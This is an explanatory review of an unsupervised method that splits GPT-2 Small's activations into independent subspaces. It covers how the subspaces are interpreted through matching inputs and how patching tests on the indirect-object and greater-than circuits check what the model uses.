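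The same reasoning appears in independent subspace analysis, an older signal processing problem in which the goal is to recover several independent multidimensional sources from a mixture. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* uses the determinant argument to show that, for orthogonal matrices, minimising the dependence between components is equivalent to minimising the sum of their entropies.

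For NDM the connection is looser, and Huang and Hahn call it heuristic. NDM minimises the average distance rather than the average log distance, because the logarithm brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. The two could favour different partitions, since a plain average gives more weight to activations with distant neighbours, while the logarithm is very sensitive to pairs that almost coincide.

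The argument gives NDM a purpose even where features don't form strictly exclusive groups, since independent subspaces are still useful units to study. But a variable that a researcher can name may not have its own subspace. The benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tests whether methods can isolate a city's country and its continent separately. The country nearly determines the continent, so Huang and Hahn doubt that a model would naturally represent them in separate subspaces, and think NDM might merge them even if it did. Researchers can direct a supervised search to find the continent alone, but nothing directs NDM to do so.

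### Deciding how many subspaces there are

Gradient descent can adjust R but not the number of blocks or their sizes. NDM therefore starts with many small blocks of equal size (24 blocks of 32 dimensions for GPT-2 Small) and merges those that share information. If a variable needs 64 dimensions, at least two blocks have to carry parts of it, and the contents of one will help predict the contents of the other.

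Huang and Hahn measure this overlap by mutual information, which is total correlation for just two subspaces. They estimate it with the method from *Estimating Mutual Information* by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which also uses nearest-neighbour distances. They divide the estimate by the pair's combined number of dimensions, since larger subspaces can share more information, and merge the pair if the result is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.04, two 32-dimensional subspaces with an estimated mutual information of 3.2 would merge, because 3.2 divided by 64 is 0.05.

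In the best configuration for GPT-2 Small, merging begins after 20,000 training steps and repeats every 8,000 steps. Each round merges at most one pair for every eight blocks, starting with the pairs that share the most, and no block merges twice in the same round. Merging does not change R, but the search for neighbours then covers the combined block. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. At layer 4, this took about two hours on one H100 graphics processor and left 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions each.

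This procedure can enlarge blocks but never shrink them, so every subspace it finds in GPT-2 Small has a multiple of 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect that models also use variables with only a few possible values, such as sentiment, which would need far fewer dimensions. A 32-dimensional block that contains such a variable will also contain other information.

Comparing blocks two at a time can also miss dependence among three or more blocks. Suppose three blocks hold one bit each, and the third bit is 1 only when the other two match. Any two bits are independent, so no pair would merge, yet any two determine the third. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that pairwise dependence is sometimes not enough to recover hidden subspaces, though methods that rely on it seem to work well in many practical cases.

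Grouping small pieces by mutual information also predates NDM. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) describes a procedure that separates a signal into one-dimensional components and then groups them into subspaces. Unlike that procedure, NDM keeps training R after each merge, so later steps can still move information between subspaces.

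Huang and Hahn also tried the opposite direction, splitting the space in two and then splitting each part again. This produces a tree of coarser and finer subspaces, which could be useful for variables that contain other variables, but in preliminary tests it took longer and gave no better results. They also trained neural networks to estimate the dependence between two subspaces while training R to reduce it, but this hardly lowered the mutual information. Training networks to reconstruct one subspace from the other, while training R to make this harder, worked better but still left much more mutual information than splitting by neighbour distance did.

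### Tests with a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows the correct partition. Huang and Hahn therefore first applied NDM to their toy networks, including the one with 40 features in two groups and 12 dimensions, and gave it only the activations. To check the result, they multiplied R by the matrix of true feature directions, which shows how much of each feature's direction lies in each subspace.

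The experiment started with six two-dimensional blocks. After 60,000 steps without merging, each block responded to features from only one group. Merging then produced two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group, with almost no leakage between them. Each group occupies only five dimensions, but two-dimensional blocks can only combine into subspaces with an even number of dimensions, so two six-dimensional subspaces were the only result that could separate the groups.

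The objective also fell as the separation improved. The average distance to the nearest of about a thousand activations was 0.011 midway through training, when some blocks still mixed the feature groups, and 0.004 once every block was pure. The objective doesn't refer to feature groups, so this is some reassurance that neighbour distance tracks how well the blocks separate them.

NDM also found the right partition for a network with four groups in 12 dimensions. Before merging, the two pairs of blocks that belonged together had normalised mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, and every other pair was below 0.03, so any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same two pairs.

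The method did less well on two larger networks, one with 160 features in 32 dimensions and one with 400 features in 64. Most subspaces matched a single group, but a few still mixed groups when training ended. Huang and Hahn attribute this to local minima, settings of R that no small change improves even though a better setting exists. The estimates of mutual information usually worked well, so the difficulty was mainly in the search for R. In the toy tests, they periodically chose two subspaces that had large distances and shared information, and mixed them at random so that training could restart on that part of the space. This helped less as the networks grew, and it did not help in language models.

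GPT-2 Small has 12 times as many dimensions as the largest toy network, so it would be surprising if R always reached the best solution there. There is also no known answer to check against. If a subspace seems to hold two kinds of information, that could be how the model works, or the search could have stopped too early.

The toy tests also used only networks whose groups clearly occupied orthogonal subspaces. They show that NDM can often find such a structure, but not what it does when there is none. NDM returns orthogonal subspaces for any activations because R is always orthogonal, so their orthogonality is no evidence about the model. The drop in mutual information is better evidence. In GPT-2 Small, NDM's subspaces shared much less information than blocks of raw coordinates of the same sizes. Mutual information also fell during training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, but many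 blocks of raw coordinates in that model were already fairly independent.

### Do language models form such groups?

Experiments with small transformers support part of the hypothesis. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five independent random processes. Each token was one of 432 numbers, each standing for a different combination of the five outputs, so the data didn't mark the processes as separate. To predict the next token, the model has to track the likely state of every process. Tracking them jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take two per process, or 10 in total.

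Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained model's activations. To locate the dimensions for one process, Shai and colleagues varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed. They counted a total of 14 dimensions across the five processes, but only 12 when they pooled the data, so the subspaces were nearly orthogonal but overlapped slightly. Wider models gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint representation.

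Natural text doesn't consist of independent processes, so a variation on the experiment is more relevant to real language models. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which means that a representation that keeps the processes separate loses useful information. Early in training, the models still used about 10 dimensions. They continued to do so when there was little noise, but gradually used more dimensions when there was more. This suggests that transformers tend to separate factors, but do so less fully when separation would reduce accuracy enough. Shai and colleagues used the known processes to find their subspaces, and they conclude that finding such subspaces in other models will require unsupervised tools.

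The number of available dimensions also matters. When Huang and Hahn gave a toy network four groups of features but only 10 dimensions, the two larger groups, whose individual features appear less often, shared directions. With 16 dimensions, even some features within the same group became orthogonal. So a model's subspaces may reflect its capacity and how common each feature is, as well as which features exclude one another.

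Correlated features pose a more serious difficulty. Huang and Hahn's groups are independent, so knowing which feature is active in one group doesn't help predict which is active in another. Words in real text are often correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The words "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gave them overlapping directions. This overlap helps reconstruction, because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". Related words formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but came back when training penalised large weights, a common practice for language models.

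"December" and "Christmas" occur together, so they are neither mutually exclusive nor independent, and the network that Prieto and colleagues studied aligns them instead of making them orthogonal. NDM would probably put such features in the same subspace, since separating them would leave the subspaces sharing information. Several features in that subspace could then be active at once, so it would not behave like a variable in a program. This seems likely for a topic subspace, since a text can be about both licensing and software. Prieto and colleagues' network isn't a transformer and doesn't predict text, so their result shows that correlated features can be arranged this way, but not how often GPT-2 does it.

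### A partition compared with a list of features

The most widely used unsupervised alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produces a list of separate features, such as one for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary". Its output doesn't indicate that these are two values of the same variable, so a researcher has to interpret each feature and notice the connection. In a partition, both should be directions within a single subspace, and examining a few values can suggest a label for the whole subspace.

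The difference also affects interventions. To change "John" to "Mary" with an SAE, the researcher has to turn one feature off and another on. Turning on only "Mary" would produce an activation that represents both names, and turning off only "John" would produce one that represents no previous token. Swapping the contents of a subspace makes both changes at once, and the same operation works for any two names.

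Huang and Hahn nevertheless built subspaces from SAE features, adapting a procedure that Engels and colleagues published in 2024. They grouped features whose directions had high cosine similarity. For each group in turn, they reconstructed a set of activations using only that group's features. They removed the part of these reconstructions that lay in directions assigned to earlier groups, then kept the directions in which the rest varied most as a new subspace. They stopped once the subspaces covered the whole space. If the groups ran out first, the leftover directions completed the partition.

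The order of the groups affects the result. Suppose the first group's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the second group's features vary along (1, 1, 0). The removal step then leaves only (0, 1, 0) for the second group, although its features do not point that way. Clustering by cosine similarity may also work poorly for exclusive features. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, some pairs have strongly negative similarity even though all five lie in the same plane.

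The best of these partitions used ten clusters. It averaged 0.56 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much the effect of patching concentrates in one subspace, compared with 0.71 for NDM and at most 0.38 for simpler baselines. SAE features therefore contain some information about which features belong together, but this procedure recovers less of it than NDM does.

Newer methods build subspaces into the autoencoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with small blocks of directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that these assume an activation is a sum of contributions from a few low-dimensional subspaces, chosen from a large collection. In the version it examines, the featurizer projects the activation onto every block and keeps only the few blocks with the largest projections. One block in a vision model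 represented a continuous range of images from cabbages to cauliflowers, which an ordinary SAE would have to cover with separate features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar design with a penalty that lets each block use only as many dimensions as its feature needs. This could avoid NDM's restriction of subspace sizes to multiples of 32.

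The dimensions of an NDM partition of GPT-2 Small must add up to 768, so it can have at most 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions, and every activation has a component in each one. Unlike a partition's subspaces, the blocks in a block-sparse dictionary may overlap, and most are inactive on any given input, so a dictionary can contain many more of them. Dictionaries therefore suit concepts that appear only occasionally, such as cauliflowers, while a partition more naturally suits variables like position, which have a value at every token.

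## Does a subspace carry the same kind of information on every input?

NDM found 11 subspaces at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Huang and Hahn label each one by inspecting its preimages, the sets of inputs that give nearly the same activation in that subspace. If a subspace keeps its role, the inputs in each of its preimages should match on the same property, such as the previous token.

### Reading a vector through the inputs that produce it

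*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of reading activations. Suppose an activation encodes only that the subject of the sentence is John. "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" would produce the same activation, and a sentence whose subject is Mary would produce a different one. Someone who sees only the activation can't tell which sentence about John the model received, so the information in the activation is whatever those sentences share.

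Two inputs hardly ever produce exactly the same vector, so the formal definition of a preimage allows some tolerance:

preimage of z = all inputs x for which D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the model's activation for x, D is a distance measure, and ε is a threshold. The researcher chooses D and ε, which leaves some room for judgement. Huang and colleagues tried different values of ε and settled on ones that let them read coherent concepts from the results.

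In one example, a small transformer counts how often a letter occurs in a string. For an input with three g's, the activation before the first layer's MLP was similar to those for other strings with three or four g's. After the MLP, it was similar only to those for strings with three. One layer later, at the position where the model gives its answer, strings with three of some other letter also gave similar activations, so the model had kept the count but mostly dropped which letter was counted.

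There are far too many possible texts to search, so the researchers trained a second network to propose inputs for a given activation and ran each proposal through the original model to check it. The check ensures that every input they keep belongs to the activation's preimage, but the inputs they keep may not be representative of it. If the second network systematically leaves out some kinds of input, the remaining ones will seem to have more in common than the full preimage does, and the researchers will conclude that the activation carries more information than it does.

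Huang and Hahn instead search a fixed collection of stored activations. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 sequences from MiniPile, a varied text dataset, and on 2,000 of the prompts they use for patching. This gave them 1,178,970 activations at each layer they studied. To read an activation in one subspace, they project it onto that subspace and retrieve the stored activations whose projections point in a similar direction. They usually require a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, which allows an angle of up to 32 degrees. The search is simpler than training a second network, but it can only find texts that are in the collection.

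Searching for matching texts also works better in a subspace than in the whole space. Few texts would match in all 768 dimensions, because a match would need roughly the same token, at the same position, in a text on the same topic. In a subspace that holds only the position, a match needs only a similar position.

### One token in four subspaces

Huang and Hahn's main example is the word "a" in a text that contains the phrase "copyrighted work under a different licence". They took its activation after layer 4 (the fifth layer, as numbering starts at 0) and searched for matches in four subspaces.

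One vector had a different set of neighbours in each of four subspaces, and each set reflected a different aspect of the input. In a 96-dimensional subspace, the neighbours shared the current token, "a". In a 64-dimensional subspace, they shared the previous token, "under". In one 32-dimensional subspace, they came from positions near 118, and in another, they came from texts about licences and permission.

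### The same subspaces on other inputs

Huang and Hahn tested whether these roles hold across inputs by keeping each subspace fixed and changing the token. In the current-token subspace, "under" and "different" each matched other occurrences of the same word. "Licence" had too few matches at a threshold of 0.85, so they lowered it to 0.75. The matches at 0.75 shared the current token, but Huang and Hahn suspect that the subspace also contained other information in this case.

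In the previous-token subspace, the matches for "different" shared the previous token "a", and those for "licence" shared "different". The matches for "under" reflected the two tokens before it, "copyrighted" and "work". Some contained "work" and others contained "COPYRIGHT", and Huang and Hahn found enough matches only at a similarity threshold of 0.7. If the two tokens contributed orthogonal directions of equal strength, an activation with only one of them would have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to an activation with both, which would just pass at 0.7 but fail at 0.85. For this input, "one or two previous tokens" would be a slightly more accurate label than "previous token".

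The position subspace gave positions around 117 for "under", 119 for "different", and 565 and 384 for tokens much further into their texts. These positions are approximate at a threshold of 0.85. When Huang and Hahn raised the threshold to 0.99, or about 8 degrees, the matches came from very similar positions. This makes sense if positions lie along a smooth curve, as Song and Zhong found by averaging, because a looser threshold then includes a longer stretch of the curve and gives a less precise position.

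The topic subspace is the hardest to judge. The matches for "under" were about software licences and permission, and those for "different", two tokens later, were about software development. An activation from an unrelated text matched detailed technical descriptions of medical or physical processes. Another matched online advertisements and announcements that urge the reader to do something, which are a kind of text more than a topic. Only a broad label covers all four cases, so they are weaker evidence of a stable role.

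### The full inventory at layer 4

Huang and Hahn tried to interpret every subspace at layer 4.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Recent tokens, sometimes a whole phrase |
| 1 | 128 | Recent tokens |
| 2 | 96 | Recent tokens, mostly just the current one |
| 3 | 96 | Recent tokens |
| 4 | 64 | Repetition in the text |
| 5 | 64 | Recent tokens |
| 6 | 64 | Previous token, with almost nothing about the current one |
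| 7 | 32 | Position |
| 8 | 32 | Topic, or the main thing described |
| 9 | 32 | No clear reading |
| 10 | 32 | No clear reading |

Five subspaces, which together contain two thirds of the dimensions, share the label "recent tokens", so the main example looks somewhat tidier than the whole partition. But the five aren't identical. For the token "John", subspace 0 matched first names in texts that contained several names, while subspace 1 matched "John" exactly. Huang and Hahn describe subspace 0 as coarser but covering slightly more context. Such differences are harder to express as labels that someone could check on a new input.

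Subspace 0 also varies in how much text it covers. In the phrase "for a while", it encodes only the current token at "for" and at "a". At "while", the matches share the whole phrase "for a while", which Huang and Hahn confirmed by looking at more matches and varying the threshold. They conclude that the subspace encodes the current unit of meaning, which is usually a token but can be a common phrase, and call this a kind of "internal tokenization". The refined label seems reasonable, since "for a while" works much like a single word, but they chose it after seeing the example, so it still needs testing on other phrases.

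### Layer 9 compared

Huang and Hahn also tried to interpret all 13 subspaces in the separate partition for layer 9. The table compares how many dimensions each role occupies at the two layers.

| Reported role | Layer 4 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens or local context | 512 | 416 |
| Previous token | 64 | – |
| Repetition | 64 | – |
| Output of induction heads | – | 64 |
| Grammatical role of the current token | – | 64 |
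| Position | 32 | 32 |
| Topic | 32 | 64 |
| No clear reading | 64 | 128 |

(Huang and Hahn's written summary gives the grammatical subspace 32 dimensions, but their data table gives it 64, and only 64 brings the total to 768.)

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. At layer 9, the subspace containing their output held "79" in one example and "10" in another, though Huang and Hahn had to lower the threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches for "79". In a third example, the subspace behaved less like a variable because it seemed to hold two values at once, a mixture of "activities" and "performance". Inputs with only one of the two were not close enough to match.

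The local-context subspaces tend to cover a longer stretch of text than at layer 4, such as a clause. The grammatical subspace distinguishes features such as whether a token is the subject of a sentence or begins a clause, although its categories don't always match those in grammar books. Position and topic have subspaces at both layers. The share of dimensions without a clear interpretation rises from one twelfth at layer 4 to one sixth, so the layer-4 partition is the more favourable case for interpretable roles.

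### A subspace for repetition, or for two things

The repetition subspace at layer 4 is the clearest exception to a stable role. When a fairly uncommon token has already occurred in the text, such as "water" in a passage that keeps mentioning it, the subspace groups it with other repeated tokens, even if the tokens differ. Otherwise it groups activations by their current token, as it did for "ac", which had not occurred earlier in its text. Huang and Hahn think induction heads in later layers might use the repetition signal.

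"Repetition" is therefore the wrong label for many inputs, and so is "current token". The combined label "repetition if there is any, otherwise the current token" describes two variables. When there is no repetition, the subspace appears to hold a value of something else, unlike a previous-token subspace at the first token of a text, which may simply be empty.

Huang and Hahn offer two explanations. Many texts contain no notable repetition, so the subspace may hold the current token by default until a repetition signal overwrites it. Alternatively, the subspace may really be two subspaces, one for repetition and one for the current token, that NDM failed to separate.

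We can't settle this from the matches, because cosine similarity mostly reflects the larger part of a vector. For example, a block could have one coordinate for repetition and one for each of two tokens. A repeated "water" could be (3, 1, 0) and a repeated "glass" (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/10, so they would match at a threshold of 0.85. Without repetition, they would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0. This block encodes the current token on every input, but searching for matches this way would make its role appear to change, producing the pattern that Huang and Hahn saw.

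A probe could help decide between the explanations. If it could decode the current token from this subspace when the token is a repetition, the repetition signal would not have overwritten the token's identity. If it failed on repeated tokens but succeeded on others, the default-state explanation would be more convincing.

A subspace at layer 6 gives the default-state explanation some support. It holds the output of induction heads when they are active, and in many other cases it holds more about the current token. Huang and Hahn deliberately chose examples with active induction heads to illustrate the subspace. A default state could explain why the same fallback appears at two layers, but an imperfect partition seems at least as likely. NDM could have produced the same error at both layers, particularly since information about the current token is spread over several of the layer-4 subspaces.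 It also left a few subspaces mixed in the larger toy networks, where the correct answer was known.

### Subspaces without a clear reading

The search fails on subspace 9 at layer 4 for a different reason. Almost all its activations point in nearly the same direction, so nearly every input matches every other. The activations differ mainly in length, which cosine similarity ignores. In Huang and Hahn's examples, the length ranges from about 10 to 50, except for the special token that marks the end of a text, where it is about 2,000. It is almost always small in the middle of a word that spans several tokens. Huang and Hahn could not say with confidence what the length represents. Subspace 10 shows a similar pattern, but less consistently.

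A different measure of distance might reveal more. For the letter-counting model, Huang and colleagues used Euclidean distance divided by the length of the activation under study, which is sensitive to differences in length between activations.

A subspace that is hard to interpret may still matter. Huang and Hahn found one at layer 8 with the same pattern. In a patching test on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store", it had a larger effect than any other subspace at that layer. It should encode the position of the subject in those sentences, but they speculate that it might be a more general signal not to attend to part of the text. If so, looking for a shared word or topic among the matches would probably not reveal it.

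### How much the readings can support

Huang and Hahn say that most preimages are interpretable and that a subspace usually carries the same type of information across inputs. This is a qualitative judgement. They wrote the labels after looking at the matches, and they don't report how often a label fits a randomly chosen activation. They also changed the cosine similarity threshold where 0.85 gave too few matches. Lowering it to 0.7 admits vectors up to 46 degrees apart, so a property the matches share is then weaker evidence about what the subspace holds.

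For some roles, consistency would be easy to measure. One could fix the threshold, draw activations at random, and count how many of each activation's matches share its current token, previous token or approximate position. Topic would need human judges, preferably ones who hadn't seen the proposed label. Longer-range context is also hard to identify because the shared element could be anywhere in the text. Huang and Hahn tried to highlight the relevant tokens automatically, but they warn that the method usually puts too much weight on the most recent token.

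They have put the searchable database online, so others can look beyond the published examples. Most of its text comes from MiniPile, which they also used to train NDM. Readers can reasonably use it to check the labels on ordinary variation in text, but not on kinds of text that MiniPile lacks.

The evidence that a subspace keeps the same role across inputs is therefore strongest for the current token, the previous token and position, where a wrong label would be easy to notice. It is weaker for topic, and the evidence on the repetition subspace counts against a single stable role.

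### Evidence from larger models

Huang and Hahn also interpreted two subspaces at layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using ordinary text and statements about Nobel laureates. At a first name, the first subspace matched other partial names. Once the name was complete enough to identify an economist, it matched other mentions of economists. "Information about the current name" could describe both cases. The second subspace seemed to hold information about the last person identified. At the first name "Kenneth", it still contained "Literature", the previous laureate's field. Huang and Hahn sometimes found no clear interpretation for the second subspace, and they had to lower the threshold to 0.7 for the first.

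*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) varies the inputs more systematically in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it tests individual directions, not a partition. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction at each layer in which a small change to the activation most increases the model's tendency to produce a given vocabulary token, now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

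These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions and aren't orthogonal. About 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers. The "J-space" is the set of all sums of a few such directions with nonnegative coefficients. Despite the name, it isn't a subspace, because it can contain a vector without containing its negative.

One experiment nevertheless comes close to testing this. The researchers took prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and swapped the amounts of the "France" and "China" directions in the activation. Everything orthogonal to the plane of these directions stayed the same, so this is a form of patching in a two-dimensional subspace. They made the same swap on every prompt. If the directions have the same causal role in each prompt, the model should give China's capital for the first prompt and its language for the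 second, and it did.

The researchers then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. Swaps failed more often when the original word's direction was only weakly present. A failed swap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a direction has changed its role, since the model may represent small numbers differently. The experiment shows that some directions keep their causal role across several questions, but it can't show that most do.

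The same researchers also found information that was readable in every task but affected the output in only some. They gave the model four kinds of task using passages in a particular language. With a Spanish passage, the "Spanish" direction was active in all four. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to identify the passage's language. When it was asked about a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

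In another experiment, even the information that could be read out depended on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue text with a fixed line width, the number directions were inactive, and changing them did not move the line break. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, they became active, and the same change altered its answer from 46 to 65 in one passage. Gurnee and colleagues had found that another Claude model wraps lines using a character count held in a six-dimensional subspace. If Sonnet 4.5 does something similar, it keeps a count for wrapping lines and writes that count along the number directions only when a question requires it.

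## Does changing one subspace change only one thing the model uses?

The matches that Huang and Hahn retrieved show what information a subspace contains, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, they patched the NDM subspaces of GPT-2 Small one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. They chose two tasks for which other researchers had already traced the circuit, the set of components that carries out a behaviour. Knowing the circuit lets us predict where a piece of information should be and what should happen if it changes.

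### Two tasks with known circuits

The indirect object task uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in 2022. As Huang and Hahn summarise it, the circuit has four steps:

1. At the token after each name, attention heads copy in the name that came just before. The token "and" now carries "Mary", and "went" carries "John". This step is complete after layer 4.
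2. At the second "John", induction heads look for an earlier token that carries "John" and find "went". They copy the subject's position, meaning whether it was the first or second name in the opening clause. Other heads attend directly to the first "John" and copy both its position and the name. This step is complete after layer 6.
3. At the last token, "to", a group of heads in layers 7 and 8 attends to the second "John" and copies the subject's position and name.
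4. Name mover heads, which start in layer 9, use this information to avoid "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

Makelov and colleagues add that position is the main part of the signal in step 3. This part works roughly like an instruction not to attend to the second name, whatever that name is.

The greater-than task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the "32" to the last token, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 determine which years are greater.

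### Five patching tests

Huang and Hahn built five tests from these circuits. Each test patches the subspaces at one layer with activations from a second prompt that differs in one piece of information.

| Test | Information changed | Layer | Token patched | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | 4 | The tokens after the two names | Names swapped in the opening clause |
| 2 | Subject's position | 6 | Second mention of the subject | Names swapped in the opening clause |
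| 3 | Subject's position | 8 | Last token | Names swapped in the opening clause |
| 4 | Subject's name | 8 | Last token | Names swapped throughout |
| 5 | Starting year | 9 | Last token | Starting year changed to end in 01 |

Swapping the names in the opening clause gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This moves the subject's name from second to first, but the subject is still John. Swapping the names throughout gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the subject to Mary but keeps the subject's name second.

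In the second prompt of test 1, "and" carries "John" and "went" carries "Mary". If a patch transfers this information, the induction heads at the second "John" will attend to "and" and copy the information that the subject came first. The name mover heads will then avoid the first name, which is "Mary" in the model's actual prompt, and the model will favor "John".

Patching works best at a layer after the model has gathered the information and before it uses it. If researchers patched the previous token after layer 3, a head in layer 4 could write the original name back. If they waited until after layer 5, heads in that layer would already have copied the original name. The timing in Test 5 is less ideal because the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 have already begun to use the year.

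For the first four tests, the outcome is the drop in the gap between the logits for the two names. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the one for "John" by 3.5 before the patch and by 1.5 after it, the effect is 2. For test 5, the outcome is the drop in the total probability of the correct years, such as 33 to 99. This measure is less specific, because a patch that only disrupted the model's processing would also lower that probability. A rise in the probability of the years 02 to 32 would be more specific evidence that the patch changed the starting year the model uses to 01. Each effect is an average over 1,000 prompts with randomly chosen wording.

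### Measuring concentration

If a single subspace holds the information, patching it should have a large effect and patching any other should have almost none. Huang and Hahn measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the effect of patching subspace i, and S is the number of subspaces. Suppose four subspaces have effects of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Three pairs of effects differ by 8, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 6 × 8 = 48. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, so G = 0.75. Effects of 4, 4, 0 and 0 would give 0.5, and four equal effects would give 0.

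The score in the first case is only 0.75, even though the concentration is perfect, because the highest possible score is (S − 1)/S, where S is the number of subspaces. The maximum is 0.91 with 11 subspaces and 0.92 with 13, so scores for partitions with different numbers of subspaces are not quite comparable.

A partition could also score well just by having one huge subspace among many tiny ones, since the huge one would probably contain the information along with nearly everything else. Huang and Hahn therefore calculate a second score after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions. A partition could still do well on that score by packing most of the variation into a few dimensions, so they calculate a third after dividing each effect by the subspace's variance, which measures how widely its activations spread.

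The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the effects of patching are spread across subspaces, and it is higher when a few subspaces account for most of the effect. A threshold of 0.6 for a partition was chosen after looking at several sets of effects. In test 5, for example, patching one subspace lowered the probability of the correct years by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest drop was 5.4 points, and the other eleven were below 2. The Gini coefficient for these effects is 0.72. In sets where it was around 0.5, quite a few subspaces shared the effect.

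### The scores

The table gives the Gini coefficient of the unadjusted effects in each test. The last column averages all 15 scores, three for each test.

| Partition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, most variance in the smallest subspace | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
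| Principal components, least variance in the smallest subspace | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

NDM has the highest average by a clear margin, and its result in test 1 is close to perfect. Patching the 64-dimensional subspace that Huang and Hahn had labelled "previous token" lowered the logit gap by 3.60, while patching any other subspace lowered it by at most 0.03. Makelov and colleagues measured an average gap of about 3.3 to 3.5 on similar prompts, so a drop of 3.60 would remove the model's usual preference for the correct name. The patching result supports the label, which Huang and Hahn had assigned by reading matches.

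The results for layer 8 are weaker. The score for the subject's name is 0.50, or 0.55 after adjusting for dimensions, both below the researchers' threshold of 0.6. Only the score adjusted for variance, 0.79, is above it. The pattern is reversed for the subject's position, which scores 0.63 and 0.70 on the first two measures and 0.38 on the third. These low scores are not visible in the overall average of 0.71.

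The SAE clusters do better than NDM on the unadjusted effects in both tests at layer 8. But their scores fall to 0.39 and 0.31 after adjusting for dimensions, which suggests that much of the effect came from a large subspace. The SAE clusters also have a slightly lower ceiling because they form only seven to nine subspaces per layer. Dividing each method's average score by its average ceiling narrows the gap between NDM and the SAE clusters only from 0.15 to about 0.13.

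The prompts use many different names, so these scores also help show whether a variable stays in the same subspace across prompts. If GPT-2 kept "John" in one subspace and "Mary" in another, the average effect would be spread over both, and the coefficient would fall. A high score is therefore evidence that the information lies in the same subspace for most names, though it could still lie elsewhere on a minority of prompts.

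The coefficient measures whether one piece of information is concentrated in one subspace, but not whether that subspace also contains other information. A subspace that held both the subject's position and name would score well in tests 3 and 4. To rule this out, we would need to patch the same subspace with both kinds of swap and check that only one changes the output.

The layer-9 subspace with the largest effect in test 5, for example, appears to hold the starting year on greater-than prompts, but on ordinary text it holds whatever token the induction heads have copied, such as "ant". "Starting year" would therefore be a good description of its causal role only in that test.

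### A subspace with a clear effect and no clear reading

Subspace 9 at layer 8, which Huang and Hahn could not interpret on ordinary text, has the largest effect on the subject's position. Patching it lowered the logit gap by 2.31, compared with 0.78 and 0.30 for the next two subspaces. Subspace 9's activation is very large at the end-of-text marker. This would inflate its variance and could explain why the variance-adjusted score for test 3 is so low.

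Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which is trained on the effects of swaps, to look for a single direction for the subject's position at the same layer and token. Patching along it reduced the logit gap by 141% on average, so the model usually came to favour the wrong name. Patching NDM's subspace reduces the gap by about two thirds, although the subspace has 32 dimensions. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ, and we should expect a method trained to change the output to change it more.

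They also calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would most shift the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This is good evidence that the model represents the subject's position along roughly one direction at this point in the model. Measuring how much of that direction lies inside subspace 9 would show whether the two methods found the same thing.

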